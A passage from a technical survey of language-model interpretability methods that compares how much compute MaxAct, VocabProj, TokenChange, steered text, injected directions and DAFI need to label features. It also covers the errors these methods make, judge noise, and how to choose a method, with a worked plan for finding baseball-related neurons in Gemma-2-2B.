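| Steered text, 12 short texts | 300 per feature | 8.7 × 10¹⁷ | About 500 |
| Steered text, 72 longer texts | 7,200 per feature | 2.1 × 10¹⁹ | About 11,000 |
| Injected direction, 32 scales | 1,600 per feature | 4.7 × 10¹⁸ | None |
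| Injected direction, trained model | 50 per feature | 1.5 × 10¹⁷, plus training | None |
| DAFI | Varies | Not estimated | 758,000 |
| Claude Code, no token limit | Varies | Not estimated | 13.3 million |

The last two explainer figures and the one for TokenChange come from Liu and colleagues. TokenChange's figure of 4,840 tokens probably includes scoring, since an explainer needs far fewer to read 40 tokens and a short instruction. DAFI, which runs several rounds of tests and revisions, uses 157 times as many tokens as TokenChange. Labeling every neuron in Gemma-2-2B with DAFI would take about 180 billion explainer tokens.

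Limiting an agent's token budget can increase the number of tokens it uses per feature that passes testing. When Liu's team limited Claude Code to roughly DAFI's token budget, the agent still used 3.1 million tokens per feature because it always finished its first round. Only 2 of the 25 features passed all the tests, so it used 39 million tokens per pass. Without a limit, 19 passed, at 17.5 million tokens each. If DAFI's 80% pass rate on 250 features also applies to the sample behind its token count, DAFI used slightly under a million tokens per pass.

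EleutherAI estimated in 2024 that labeling 1.5 million GPT-2 features from activating text would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. At those rates, labeling all of Gemma-2-2B's neurons would cost about $210, $1,360 or $32,000, respectively. The choice of explainer and prompt changed the cost by a factor of about 150, similar to the published gap in computation between MaxAct and VocabProj.

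### Which errors the methods share

The methods fail in different cases, so labels from a method that uses less compute aren't just noisier versions of labels from one that uses more. "No comparison" means that the studies covered so far don't test the point.

| Source of error | MaxAct | VocabProj | TokenChange | Steered text | Injected direction | DAFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer depth | Late features may have no clear trigger | Worst in early layers | Worst in early layers | Chaotic early, weak late | Worse in late layers | Little difference |
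| MLP instead of residual SAE features | Predicts steering less well | Predicts steering less well | Predicts steering less well | No comparison | No comparison | No comparison |
| Meanings that are not words | Finds them if they show in the text | Misses them | Mostly misses them | Best suited to them | Depends on what the model can put into words | Limited by its token lists |
| Promotion confused with suppression | Describes neither | Yes | Yes | No, if the explainer sees the signs separately | Tests only one sign | No |
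| Steering strength | No effect | No effect | Changes the ranking | Can change or destroy the effect | Changes the answer, unless trained | Adjusts it for each feature |
| Choice of text | Depends on the corpus | No effect | Random text can hide the effect | Prompts can hide the effect | Depends on the question | The agent chooses its own |
| No known activating text | Can't label | Can label | Can label | Can label | Can label | Has to find a trigger first |

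**Layer depth** affects nearly every method, but not in the same direction. VocabProj is least reliable in early layers. Its lists there often repeat the trigger, so agreement between a MaxAct label and a VocabProj label is weak evidence about the output. Liu and colleagues report that in the middle layers, neither activating text nor projection alone reliably describes the effect of steering.

**MLP features** scored lower than residual stream features on the 2025 output test with all three methods (MaxAct, VocabProj and TokenChange), so combining the methods' labels is unlikely to fix this weakness.

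VocabProj, TokenChange and DAFI can describe **meanings that are not words**, such as tone, layout or position, only by listing tokens that those meanings make more likely. DAFI's token-coverage score doesn't reveal this limitation because it uses the same kind of list. MaxAct can do better when the pattern is visible in the activating text, as with a feature that fires on numbered lists, but a pattern in the input isn't necessarily the feature's effect.

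Confusing promotion with suppression is the easiest error to fix. VocabProj and TokenChange already give each token a sign, so the fix is only to give the explainer separate labeled lists of promoted and suppressed tokens.

The strength of the intervention and the choice of text affect only the methods that run the model. A researcher can detect the resulting errors by repeating the measurement with other prompts and strengths and checking whether the label changes. VocabProj gives the same token list every time, but that list may still be wrong.

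Projection has two further weaknesses. "Glitch tokens", which appeared so rarely in training that their vectors can have extreme lengths, can distort its results. A projected score is a dot product, so a token with a very long vector can rank high regardless of its meaning. Avrahamy and colleagues had to exclude such tokens because their search kept converging on them. They also found that repeatedly removing a neuron's top tokens and treating the next ones as a separate meaning worked no better than chance. Reading further down a VocabProj list is therefore a poor way to find a neuron's other meanings.

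MaxAct is weak on text that activates a feature only moderately. On texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation, a judge preferred Avrahamy's merged labels to Transluce's MaxAct++ labels in 63–69% of comparisons. The merged labels also did better on moderate activations than labels that combined top activating texts with projected tokens, though the two were nearly tied on the strongest activations. Choosing examples from the whole range of activations, as Paulo and colleagues did, partly corrects this weakness.

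### Explainer and judge noise

Every method except self-explanation depends on a separate explainer. The instructions given to the explainer can affect the labels, so a small difference between two methods may only reflect which one had the better prompt.

Judges add noise when they score the labels. A useless label passes the 2025 output test a third of the time, so one pass is weak evidence that a particular feature's label is good. If a researcher runs the test three times, with new texts and new competing features each time, a useless label will pass all three about 4% of the time (1 in 27).

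Detecting a small difference between methods requires testing them on many features. When two methods score near 50% on separate samples, each sample needs about 770 features before a 5-point difference exceeds its 95% margin of error. Testing both methods on the same features usually reduces that number, but a comparison on 100 features can still detect only large differences.

Graded scores have the same problem near a pass mark. When Liu and colleagues had a second model rescore DAFI's labels, the two models' token-coverage scores differed by 0.13 on average. More than a fifth of DAFI's joint passes were within 0.1 of the pass mark, so many of them could fail under a different judge model. The rank correlation between the two models' scores was 0.81 for token coverage but only 0.65 for the link between trigger and effect.

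Collecting more judgments can reduce random disagreement, but it can't correct a test that favors one kind of evidence. For example, the output test favors descriptions that name the literal words a feature promotes, no matter how many times it is repeated.

### Choosing a method

The right method depends on what the label is for, how many features need one and whether activation data already exist.

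MaxAct is the best starting point for finding out when a feature fires, for example to monitor a model for certain requests. The examples should cover the whole range of activations, and the tests should include near misses. Adding projected tokens to the explainer's prompt takes almost no extra compute and improved the input scores in every group of features in the 2025 comparison.

For labeling a whole dictionary by effect, VocabProj is the only output-based method that uses negligible compute compared with the explainer. It works best in late layers. Kurtosis takes little compute and can help identify unreliable token lists. Avrahamy and colleagues measured it for neurons that earlier work had linked to single clear concepts. The median kurtosis of these neurons was at the 90th percentile of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B and at the 95th in OLMo-7B. A researcher could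 skip the explainer for features with low kurtosis, or use TokenChange on them instead.

TokenChange is most useful for a few hundred features in early or middle layers. That number is well below the break-even point, and later layers still do much of the processing. The prompts should be texts that activate the feature if the goal is to learn what it does in normal use, and random texts if the goal is steering.

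Steered text is worth the extra computation for features that affect tone, style or layout, provided that the explainer also sees unsteered text and the researcher tests random directions with an equally strong effect. Injecting a direction makes most sense for parts of a model with no vocabulary of their own, such as the vision encoders that Ferrando and colleagues studied, or when a model trained to name features already exists.

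For **rare and dead features**, VocabProj or TokenChange should come first. The words the feature promotes should then guide a search for text that activates it. The resources DAFI requires are easiest to justify for **a handful of important features** whose trigger and effect both need explaining, and its labels should then be tested on new contexts that the agent didn't choose.

To **steer a model toward a subject**, a researcher can combine the methods and pay for the expensive ones only where they matter. Suppose the subject is baseball and the candidates are all 239,616 neurons of Gemma-2-2B:

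1. Project every neuron and search the token lists for words such as "inning" and "pitcher". This takes seconds and needs no explainer.
2. Run TokenChange on the best 200 candidates. This takes about 206,000 tokens of model runs, a fifteenth of MaxAct's scan, and about a million explainer tokens.
3. Generate steered text for the best 20, at the strengths and on the kinds of prompts intended for actual use. With 72 texts each, the explainer reads about 220,000 tokens.
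4. If the application needs a full account of the trigger as well, run DAFI on the best five, for another 3.8 million explainer tokens.

The total is about 5 million explainer tokens, compared with 230 million for labeling every neuron with MaxAct. The first step will miss neurons in early layers whose effect on baseball words depends on later layers. Existing MaxAct labels are a useful second source of candidates for those neurons, as long as the final choice is based on the steered text.
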